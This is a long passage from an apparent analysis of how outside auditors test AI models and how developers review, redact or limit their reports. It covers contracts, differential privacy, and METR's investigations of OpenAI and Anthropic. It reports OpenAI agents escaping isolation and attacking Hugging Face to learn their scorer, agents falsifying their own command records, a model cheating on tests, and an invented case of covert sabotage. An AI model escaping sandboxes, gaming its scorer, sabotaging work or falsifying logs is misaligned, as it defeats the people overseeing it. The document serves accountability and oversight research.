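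Francis, who had co-founded a company that sold a rival method, wrote that counts could "easily" be off by 500 or more. This exaggerates the error, because noise of this size exceeds 500 in only about one in 80 counts, and 95% of the errors are below 400. But an error of 400 is large for a link that only a few hundred people clicked on.

Francis argued more broadly that ordinary grouping would have been safe enough, especially as the researchers had to work on Facebook's own systems. The evidence against this comes mainly from the US Census Bureau, which attacked its own published tables from 2010. Gong reports that it correctly reconstructed the records of 52 million people, 17% of the population. Francis replies that someone using this attack to identify a particular person would usually be wrong. His argument is reasonable for a small group of vetted auditors, but weaker for a public report,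 which can't be withdrawn and is open to attack by anyone at any time.

A much fuller version, released in February 2020, contained more than 10 trillion numbers on 38 million links and restored the breakdowns by age, gender and country. The privacy guarantee covered single actions, such as one click, but Facebook chose an epsilon small enough to give 99% of users roughly the protection of a guarantee covering all of a user's actions. King and Persily conceded that the noise would obscure small groups and might make some valid questions impossible to answer.

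Researchers have since found ways to work with the noise. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that the noise can weaken, exaggerate or reverse an apparent effect, and provide a correction. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* calculates 95% confidence intervals from the published noise, as Gong recommends. Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, used the data to study how Facebook amplifies news. They found that, among 130,448 widely shared links, shares predicted views less well when a link's audience was intensely partisan. Noise of a fixed size hardly affects the large counts for widely shared links.

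In return for the noise, the researchers got more freedom to publish. King and Persily report that Facebook kept its promise not to require approval of findings before publication. But in its *Policy guide*, Meta (Facebook's parent company) asks researchers who want to publish the ID numbers of the links they studied to submit them for review first.

#### The missing half of the users

In September 2021 Facebook disclosed an error far larger than the noise. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that the data covered only about half of US users, those who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Academics had been using the data for about two years. *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (ETCentric, 2021) credits the discovery to Fabio Giglietto, an Italian social media researcher, who compared the dataset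 with figures Facebook had released in August about its top posts.

The noise could not have hidden a gap this large from anyone who knew the true totals, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel out across many counts. Even with the noise of the 2019 version, the average of a million counts would typically be off by only about 0.2, while the missing users would lower the average in proportion to their activity.

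But outsiders didn't know the true totals, and the restrictions that came with the noise made them harder to check. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* explains that differential privacy limits the number of queries, so the company could not supply all the descriptive statistics researchers requested. The FAQ also discourages comparisons with other datasets, because these count different accounts or kinds of use, but Giglietto found the error through such a comparison. Researchers who expect noisy data may also be slower to suspect a mistake when a figure looks odd. The noise probably didn't conceal the omission, but the restrictions may have delayed its discovery.

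The omission made fake news look more common on Facebook than it was. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, repeated their analysis on the corrected data. The share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%, compared with 2.5% in a representative sample from the research company Nielsen. The rule that a link needed about 100 public shares to be in the dataset distorted the result more than leaving out half the country did. It accounted for most of the remaining difference, because fake news was more likely than other links to pass that threshold.

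Differential privacy can't detect missing data, because its guarantee covers only the records that someone has submitted. A company could exploit this. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies a company that has an unfair model and picks the sample it gives the auditor so that the fairness score looks good. Adding noise to that score would protect the people in the sample but wouldn't expose the deception. An auditor would also need a way to verify the input, such as signed and numbered transcripts.

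### Who sets epsilon and owns the budget

Dwork and colleagues describe epsilon as "a parameter chosen by policy", so the mathematics does not determine its value. Kifer and colleagues rank the size and division of the privacy budget among the most important policy decisions in a differentially private system. In the PySyft deployments, the data owner made that decision.

A developer that sets epsilon can block an inquiry while still answering every question. At an epsilon of 0.01, the range for the count of sabotage cases is ±300. The developer can truthfully say that it answered and followed a respected privacy standard, but nobody can tell 12 cases from none. It would be fairer for both sides to agree first on the smallest problem the report must be able to show, and then calculate epsilon from that. A range of ±12, which would separate 12 cases from zero, requires an epsilon of about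 0.25.

If several auditors share a single privacy budget, the first could use all of it on 50 routine counts. A second auditor who later suspected sabotage could then get no answers about those transcripts, because any further answer would break the privacy guarantee. New transcripts would come with a new budget, but they wouldn't show what had happened in the old ones. A developer could also use up the budget on purpose by inviting a friendly auditor first.

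Kifer and colleagues also consider giving each group its own privacy budget, with contracts that forbid the groups to share what they learn. This works for companies that keep their analyses private. It doesn't suit auditors who publish, because anyone can combine the answers in their reports, and the epsilons then add up as if there had been one budget. The contracts would also stop auditors from checking each other's results. If several auditors are to publish, they need a single budget, with part of it reserved for later investigations and someone other than the developer in charge.

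The auditor also has to trust whoever generates the noise. A developer that runs the mechanism itself could discard results it dislikes and draw new noise. At an epsilon of 0.1, it would need about seven attempts on average to get a result of zero or fewer when the true count is 12 cases of sabotage. No test of the single published figure could reveal this. An enclave could prevent it by drawing the noise once and sending the result to both sides at the same time.

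## Developer review of the auditor's report

Differential privacy adds noise to numerical results but can't check the text of a report, so a developer worried about what an auditor will write asks to read the draft before release. Contracts and news reports call this "review", which can include any of five powers: commenting on the draft, correcting its facts, redacting listed secrets, delaying publication, and approving or refusing the whole report. An auditor who agrees to "review" without asking which powers it includes may find out only when there are unfavorable findings to publish.

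### What each power can stop

Suppose the auditor in the invented case drafts a report containing all four outputs: the count of 12 sabotage cases in 10,000 transcripts, one full transcript, the vector, and the sentence about the training reward.

A developer with only a right to comment can't stop any of them. It can ask the auditor to add that 99.88% of the transcripts showed no sabotage, and the auditor can agree or ignore the request. The advance copy also gives the developer time to prepare a public reply.

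A right to correct facts lets the developer stop false statements. If the developer can show that engineers had told the model to plant faults in 2 of the 12 cases, the auditor has to change the count to 10. Statements that mix fact and judgement are harder to settle. The developer may insist that "covert sabotage" is factually wrong and "coding error" is right, so the contract needs to name someone to decide when the developer and auditor disagree.

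When a developer has the right to redact listed secrets, how much it can remove depends on the list. If the list covers the model's architecture, training rewards and internal tools, the developer can remove the vector, the sentence about the reward and parts of the transcript, but not the count. But if the list is just "any non-public information", the developer can remove everything the auditor learned on site.

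Letting developers delay publication makes sense for faults that criminals could exploit before the developer fixes them. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies AI behaviour, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that could soon cause harm and have a specific, feasible fix. The policy puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. That seems right, because readers need to know about sabotage by a model even if nobody knows how to fix it. A delay with an end date can't suppress a finding permanently, but the finding loses much of its value if the developer releases the model in the meantime.

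A developer with a right to approve or refuse can stop all four outputs for any reason or none. If the auditor needs written approval, the developer can stop them by not replying. It can also threaten to refuse in order to obtain changes that it has no other right to demand.

### The contract clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The excerpts refer to the tester variously as "Supplier", "Researcher" and "Receiving Party", so they probably come from more than one contract, and no single tester necessarily agreed to all the quoted terms.

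Under the publication clause, the auditor either keeps the right to use its own work for research and education or receives that right back from OpenAI under licence. The licence option implies that OpenAI can own the auditor's results. The use must be non-commercial and must not disclose confidential information without written permission. The auditor must also submit the work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

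That last condition gives the developer full power to approve or refuse. As published, the clause lists no acceptable reasons for refusing and sets no deadline for an answer. The word "disclosure" extends it beyond reports, for example to a conference talk.

The next sentence of the contract defines OpenAI's confidential information to include its non-public models, their outputs, and any work the auditor "created or discovered" by using them. This covers everything in the invented case, because the transcripts are outputs of an unreleased model and the auditor derived the count, the vector and the sentence about the reward from them. The figure "12 in 10,000" is confidential because of where it came from, even though it reveals no technology.

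A model's outputs count as non-public if OpenAI has not released the model by the date on which the auditor proposes to publish. But the definition covers "versions and snapshots", so results from an early version that OpenAI never released stay confidential even after OpenAI releases a later version. If a developer cancels a launch because an auditor found sabotage, the model remains non-public, so a finding serious enough to stop a release could stay secret for longer than a trivial one.

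A separate confidentiality clause covers the auditor's work, the terms of the contract, and almost anything the auditor learns about OpenAI's business or research. An auditor bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had the right to block the report. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these terms itself.

The exceptions are fairly ordinary. Information is not confidential if it is already public, if the auditor already had it, or if someone else was entitled to pass it on. Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which the auditor must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. By then most audit findings would concern a model that few people still use. The auditor may also comply with a law or court order, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the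 published excerpts allows an auditor to approach a regulator on its own initiative.

OpenAI describes the purpose of its review more narrowly than the contract does. It says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results. It names three reports that auditors published after this check: one on GPT-5 by METR, another on GPT-5 by the security firm Irregular, and one on the earlier model o1 by Apollo Research. Because these are all reports that OpenAI approved, readers can't tell from them whether it has ever refused one.

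In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams both had to approve the published summary (METR, 2026). Communications staff manage a company's public image, so they are an odd choice for checking trade secrets. METR said it had an informal understanding that the review concerned confidentiality, not conclusions about risk, and that it didn't change any conclusions or soften any wording because of the review. The summary did report that METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same setup.

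METR also warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore thought readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The summary's main conclusion was reassuring, since METR didn't believe the model could fully automate AI research. Nobody yet knows whether an informal understanding would hold for a finding that threatened a launch.

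### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies what publication terms applied to outsiders who had tested their models before release. Companies could select several answers.

According to OpenAI's answers, auditors who independently test a released model may publish without approval, but results from tests before release need approval. OpenAI also prints excerpts of auditors' reports in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. It agrees on the excerpts with the auditor but has "the final say". In some cases it writes its own summary instead and shows it to the auditor before publication. It did not select the option of promising in advance to reproduce an independent report without redactions.

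Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, did select that option, along with three others, including publication by the auditor after company review and possible redaction. Its answers are hard to assess because they described testing that it intended to arrange. It preferred not to name the testing organisations, so outsiders cannot ask them whether Zhipu kept its promise. xAI, which develops the Grok models, replied that it had not commissioned any outside testing before release and skipped the question about publication.

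Under OpenAI's distinction, auditors can avoid the approval clause by repeating a test on the released model and publishing the new result. This works for questions about how a model answers prompts, but not for the invented case, because the 10,000 internal transcripts exist only on the developer's servers and record what an earlier version did during development.

In spring 2026, METR used a different method for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It first wrote a private report for each participating company (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The companies approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. With this method, a developer approves facts before it sees how the auditor will use them. It can still withhold a fact that the auditor needs, but it has no say over what the auditor writes about the facts it has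 approved.

### The pledges and the October negotiations

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days and said that assessors should have "editorial independence". According to Reuters, OpenAI added that assessors should control their findings while labs remain able to protect sensitive information. Both companies could keep these promises and still redact heavily, because they could remove evidence from a report without editing its conclusions.

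Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) asked for access equivalent to an employee's, arguing that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on each. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had already called for detailed public reports at least every quarter. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter whose demands included independent control of findings.

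None of this was binding on the companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed with President Trump at the end of September, included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work. Anthropic had announced Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. The terms therefore depended on private negotiations.

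Reuters reported on those negotiations in October, citing anonymous sources. Two of them said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, much like the 2025 clauses.

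OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This was a considerable concession, since its published contracts required written approval.

Anthropic replied that, in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, it had made clear that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with it.

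The stated reason is that a newcomer may well misread an unfamiliar system. That justifies letting Anthropic point out mistakes in a comment, but not letting it refuse publication. A new firm also gains editorial freedom only after Anthropic has decided to trust it, and a harsh first report could easily delay that. Amodei's promise, as Reuters quotes it, made no exception for newcomers.

### OpenAI's terms of November 2026

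OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they compute. Apollo Research set out its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For METR and Goodfire, the table relies on OpenAI's wording as quoted by thezvi, and on OpenAI's general statement that assessors can publish after it has redacted confidential information. The US radio network NPR reported that statement in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio.

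| Auditor | Scope | Duration | What it may publish | What OpenAI may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) | No length given | Its findings, after redaction | Confidential information |
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether tests or internal use reveal such attempts, and whether the reasoning behind them is detectable | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
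| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training, to find and correct faults | No length given | Lessons and findings as the work progresses | Confidential information |

Apollo has the strongest protection against a developer that wants to hide bad news, but the word "simply" means the rule blocks only redactions for which the developer can find no other justification. In the invented case, the sentence about the training reward is both unfavourable and confidential, so OpenAI could remove it as confidential. The same principle covers what Apollo gets to see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI agreed not to withhold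 data merely because it might look bad.

Transluce has editorial control over its report and will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. If Transluce were the auditor in the invented case, it could not publish even the count of 12, because the model is unreleased, and no one would have to argue that the number was secret. By Apollo's reasoning in September, some of the worst problems may first appear during internal use, so this restriction could hide more than all the redactions combined.

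Under Transluce's terms, the full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take a dispute about a redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to this committee. The committee is independent of the executives but belongs to the organisation under assessment. The agreement provides no such path to a regulator or the public.

OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This gives readers some of the information that a report usually lacks when a developer refuses a request. For example, if OpenAI refused to let Transluce search the internal transcripts for sabotage, readers could learn that Transluce had asked, though not what the search would have found.

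Apollo calls a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Under the 2025 confidentiality clause, the contract's own terms were secret. An auditor who can publish the terms can at least warn readers about them.

Goodfire's role differs from that of the other three. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" is its own researchers, who will use the results to improve their models. In structured transparency terms, most of this work is a service provider flow, in which an outsider computes something for the data's owner. It may make the models safer without giving the public much evidence. Thezvi thinks it resembles contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

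### What an auditor may repeat from a conversation

Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose that, in the invented case, an engineer tells the auditor the team had known for months that a certain reward encouraged sabotage. The auditor asks the developer to confirm this. If it does, the auditor can publish the statement, and the developer is answerable for it. If it doesn't, the auditor can look for a dated record of the problem among the training files and publish that instead, subject to redaction. If there is no such record, the auditor can report only that the developer declined to confirm information relevant to whether training had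 encouraged sabotage.

Readers of that last version can't tell whether the engineer was wrong, the fact was a trade secret, or the company was embarrassed. But declining still has a downside for the developer, because the refusal appears in print, and that makes this rule better than a silent veto. Some rule of this kind makes sense because engineers misremember, exaggerate and speak about projects they know only second-hand. A published remark could also identify the person who made it.

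The rule would be fairer if auditors could easily find independent proof. Internal messages are the natural place to look for evidence of who knew what and when, but no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack channels. Apollo can talk only to employees that OpenAI has selected, though it may suggest names. According to NPR, if any other employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so an engineer can't raise a concern through Apollo without the company's knowledge.

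OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed to its process for providing statements about what assessors learn informally.

### Anthropic's terms since October

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, both under the same terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

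This gives Anthropic a broad right to redact evidence, because nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public, including the count of 12 in the invented case. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admits the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

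The companion report shows that an auditor can disagree with the developer under these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. That statement appears near the top of the published text, although Anthropic presumably didn't welcome it.

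Future evaluators at Anthropic may not get the same terms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the work with METR began well before Amodei's pledge and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR was also an established partner, so the reports provide no evidence of how Anthropic would use its right to approve a newcomer's work.

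### The developers' case for review

McCandlish defended the redactions on two grounds: the details of what speeds up Anthropic's research are commercially sensitive, and publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR. The second ground is stronger than an ordinary trade secret claim because it appeals to the public's interest as well as the company's. It is also hard to limit, because an explanation of why AI research is accelerating is useful to anyone who wants to accelerate it. The case for redacting the evidence behind a warning therefore gets stronger as the evidence improves. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the trade-off.

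Developers also fear that evaluators will carry what they know to competitors. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR tries to prevent this by telling only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model and having them refer to it by a codename. Such rules make the auditor's staff less likely to leak secrets, but they don't protect a secret that the auditor considers essential to the published report. To protect that kind of secret, the developer needs a chance to read the draft.

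Security is another reason for advance review. A report may describe how to get around a safeguard that millions of people rely on, and the developer may be the only party that knows how long a fix will take. Users whose conversations appear in a transcript will also hold the developer responsible if their data leaks.

Outsiders also make mistakes, some of which only an insider would notice. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, a figure that a less careful auditor than METR might have published. METR estimated that the company's actual progress was about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a whole company.

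METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidentally released sensitive intellectual property. It also supports trying new kinds of evaluation without the burden of a formal oversight relationship. This argument is serious because developers let evaluators in voluntarily and can stop doing so. METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face incident, said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report.

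These reasons justify different powers. Protecting rivals' targets and users' data calls for redaction, a security flaw calls for a delay, and a factual error calls for correction. None requires the power to refuse a whole report. A broad right to redact covers even unforeseen secrets, and it leaves the auditor free to publish a conclusion and say that evidence is missing. It therefore addresses the best argument for a power to refuse, which is that nobody can list every secret in advance and that harmless facts may reveal something in combination.

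### The critics' case

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that the labs' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. On this view, the wording of the review clause matters less than the developer's power to decide whether to invite evaluators back.

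Three former OpenAI employees who had worked on safety made a related criticism of the November agreements. All three were closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation before OpenAI fired them. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get access like an employee's, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and that OpenAI was quietly abandoning its chief executive's promise. Mikita Balesni recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he had asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all after a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

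The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know how the company dealt with auditors. Thezvi notes that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. Neither redactions nor declined attestations would show what employees held back, because the auditor would never have heard it.

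Other critics concentrate on scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed, since METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment and got one training run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement about what it will cover. Thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones adds that a truly independent investigation would not let the company set different terms for each assessor. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine discloses.)

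The companies have both financial and legal reasons to be cautious about publication. Reuters reports that both may soon sell shares to the public at valuations that could reach a trillion dollars. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents. A published finding of sabotage could affect the share price or become evidence in court. These risks give a company a stronger motive both to protect real secrets and to describe embarrassing facts as secrets, and an outsider who sees only the redacted page can't tell which motive led to the redactions.

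Much of this criticism concerns what auditors may see, and better publication rights can't fully address it, because even an auditor with complete editorial independence can't publish a fact that the developer never showed them. Transluce's promise to list the requests that OpenAI declined will be an early test of how much readers can learn about such limits. Transluce's six weeks on site should end in mid-January 2027. A follow-on assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, is intended for early 2027.

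## What developer review has changed in published reports

The best evidence of what developers remove from audit reports comes from auditors who have described how a developer reviewed their work, since a contract shows only what the developer may remove. A finding can be missing because the developer cut it, because the agreement never let the auditor look for it, or because the auditor held back to stay on good terms with the developer. All three affected the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators described the process in unusual detail.

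### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the program that scored their tasks worked.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. The investigators could describe the scope and terms in general, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over six days.

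The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour.

### What the scope left out

METR had published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents on 28 July, the day before the agreement. Six of the seven questions closely match ones in that proposal. The agreement left out three of its other topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be addressed. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

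Investigating the training would have required much deeper access. According to The Decoder, METR's proposal included having a model search the training data to count how often similar incidents occurred. A more thorough investigation would involve removing parts of the training data to see how they had influenced the behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The investigators found that it probably had. Its creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but readers don't learn how the training also encouraged the behaviour.

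One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why the agents followed requests on the message board. The investigators reported the remark but could not follow it up. OpenAI had also said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but this was out of scope too.

In the invented case, an auditor under this agreement could have reported the 12 cases of sabotage and the model's reasoning in each. The auditor could not have investigated which training reward encouraged the sabotage, so the report would have contained nothing about the reward for OpenAI to redact. METR listed the excluded topics in its report, so readers at least know what the investigators did not examine.

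### The transcripts that arrived late

OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice. The evidence available to them changed a great deal between visits.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Nothing with confidence, because they didn't know how complete the data was |
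| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | Much more about the agents' reasoning, but most of the activity in the attack was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The transcripts covered slightly over 90% of activity on the main message board |

The investigators received the full record of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, late on the last day of the first visit. To check the transcripts against it, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. When the investigators ran the test again on the final set of transcripts, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages.

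This test let the auditors measure how much of the record the developer had given them. OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. It chose most of the final ones by searching for the message board's address, a simple method that the investigators could understand and assess.

The extra time and data also led to a finding that probably would not have appeared if the investigation had ended after two days. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified their own records by making a transcript show one command while a different one ran. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small tests, but this ability matters to anyone who relies on such records to supervise agents.

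OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, and the company said collecting the broader data would take substantial time, so the delay doesn't show bad faith. On 3 August the investigators offered to publish using the data they had, as long as they could describe its limits. OpenAI accepted at first and then supplied the fuller set anyway. But OpenAI made that choice, and it affected the report more than any redaction the investigators disclosed.

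### What OpenAI redacted

According to the report's first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The noted redactions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI also removed some information about resets, including how often they happened and how the agents studied them. In a reset, an agent's computing environment restarted and part of its record disappeared.

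The investigators calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the message board, but they thought this was too high and put the loss at 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons for the lower figure, so readers cannot check it. The difference hardly matters to the main findings, and METR judged the redacted material on resets immaterial.

OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' written reasoning, while the investigators' private report had contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the remaining extracts, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets and adding angle brackets where they weren't sure what the agent had meant. They neither quoted nor paraphrased one passage in which an agent had seemed unsure whether falsified commands would fool the scorer. It was not among the 30, and they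 thought a paraphrase would seem more precise than their understanding of it.

The trade secret argument for this limit is rather weak. Apollo Research considers written reasoning valuable to rivals mainly in bulk, and another 70 short extracts are too few to count as that. A single extract could still reveal something about how OpenAI trains its models, so the company may have had good reasons in particular cases, though a fixed limit doesn't require it to give them.

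### What OpenAI asked the investigators to change

The review also led to changes other than redactions. OpenAI sent comments on at least four occasions between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators write that they made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. They don't list these changes.

Some comments must have improved the report. OpenAI's larger test of the transcripts, for example, gave the investigators a better estimate of how much was missing. Changes to emphasis and tone are harder to assess, because they leave no mark on the page. If a draft had opened with the falsified records and the final version had moved them to page 17, every fact would still be there, but fewer readers would notice them. (In the published version they are in the opening summary.)

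The review also gave OpenAI an advantage in presenting its own side. OpenAI saw every draft and used the investigation in writing its own report, while the investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. Both reports came out on 26 August, and the press covered them together, as Forlini (2026) did in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

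### METR's report on GPT-5

A year earlier, OpenAI had reviewed METR's report on GPT-5, which METR published on 7 August 2025 with a note about its independence. When readers on the forum LessWrong asked about the review, Lucas Sato replied for METR that the redactions covered some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August, and details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist". Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

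The most significant item on his list is the checklist, a set of questions that OpenAI answered about the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The wording of such assurances can matter a great deal. A developer that writes "we did not train the model to hide its reasoning" makes a stronger claim than one that writes "we did not intend to". METR saw the exact wording and was satisfied, but readers could not assess it themselves.

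METR concluded that GPT-5 and similar models were unlikely to pose a risk of automating AI research or of spreading beyond human control. In a November 2025 report that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve, METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement. Its June 2026 summary on GPT-5.6 Sol needed the same approval and was also reassuring overall. METR may well have been right each time. But OpenAI had little reason to block these conclusions, so the reports don't show what it would have done with an alarming one.

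### When the auditor reviews the developer's redactions

Anthropic used a different arrangement for its first report on sabotage risk, publishing it with an internal review and an outside review by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe.

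For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. The information Anthropic shared included how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for improvements in training methods) had grown between models. Outsiders needed this to assess part of Anthropic's argument, which was that its new models were not very different from earlier ones.

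METR has used this arrangement again. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) promised an updated review if later changes to the public text materially affected its opinion. This promise makes it harder for a developer to alter the document after a favourable review. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that the public version omits and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

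Readers of a redacted report normally have to trust the developer that the missing passages are harmless. Here METR, an outsider, has read them and can object in public. However, the developer still writes the main report and chooses most of its evidence. METR could judge whether Anthropic had hidden too much of its argument, but it had to ask for anything Anthropic had left out of the argument entirely.

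### Auditors who want to be invited back

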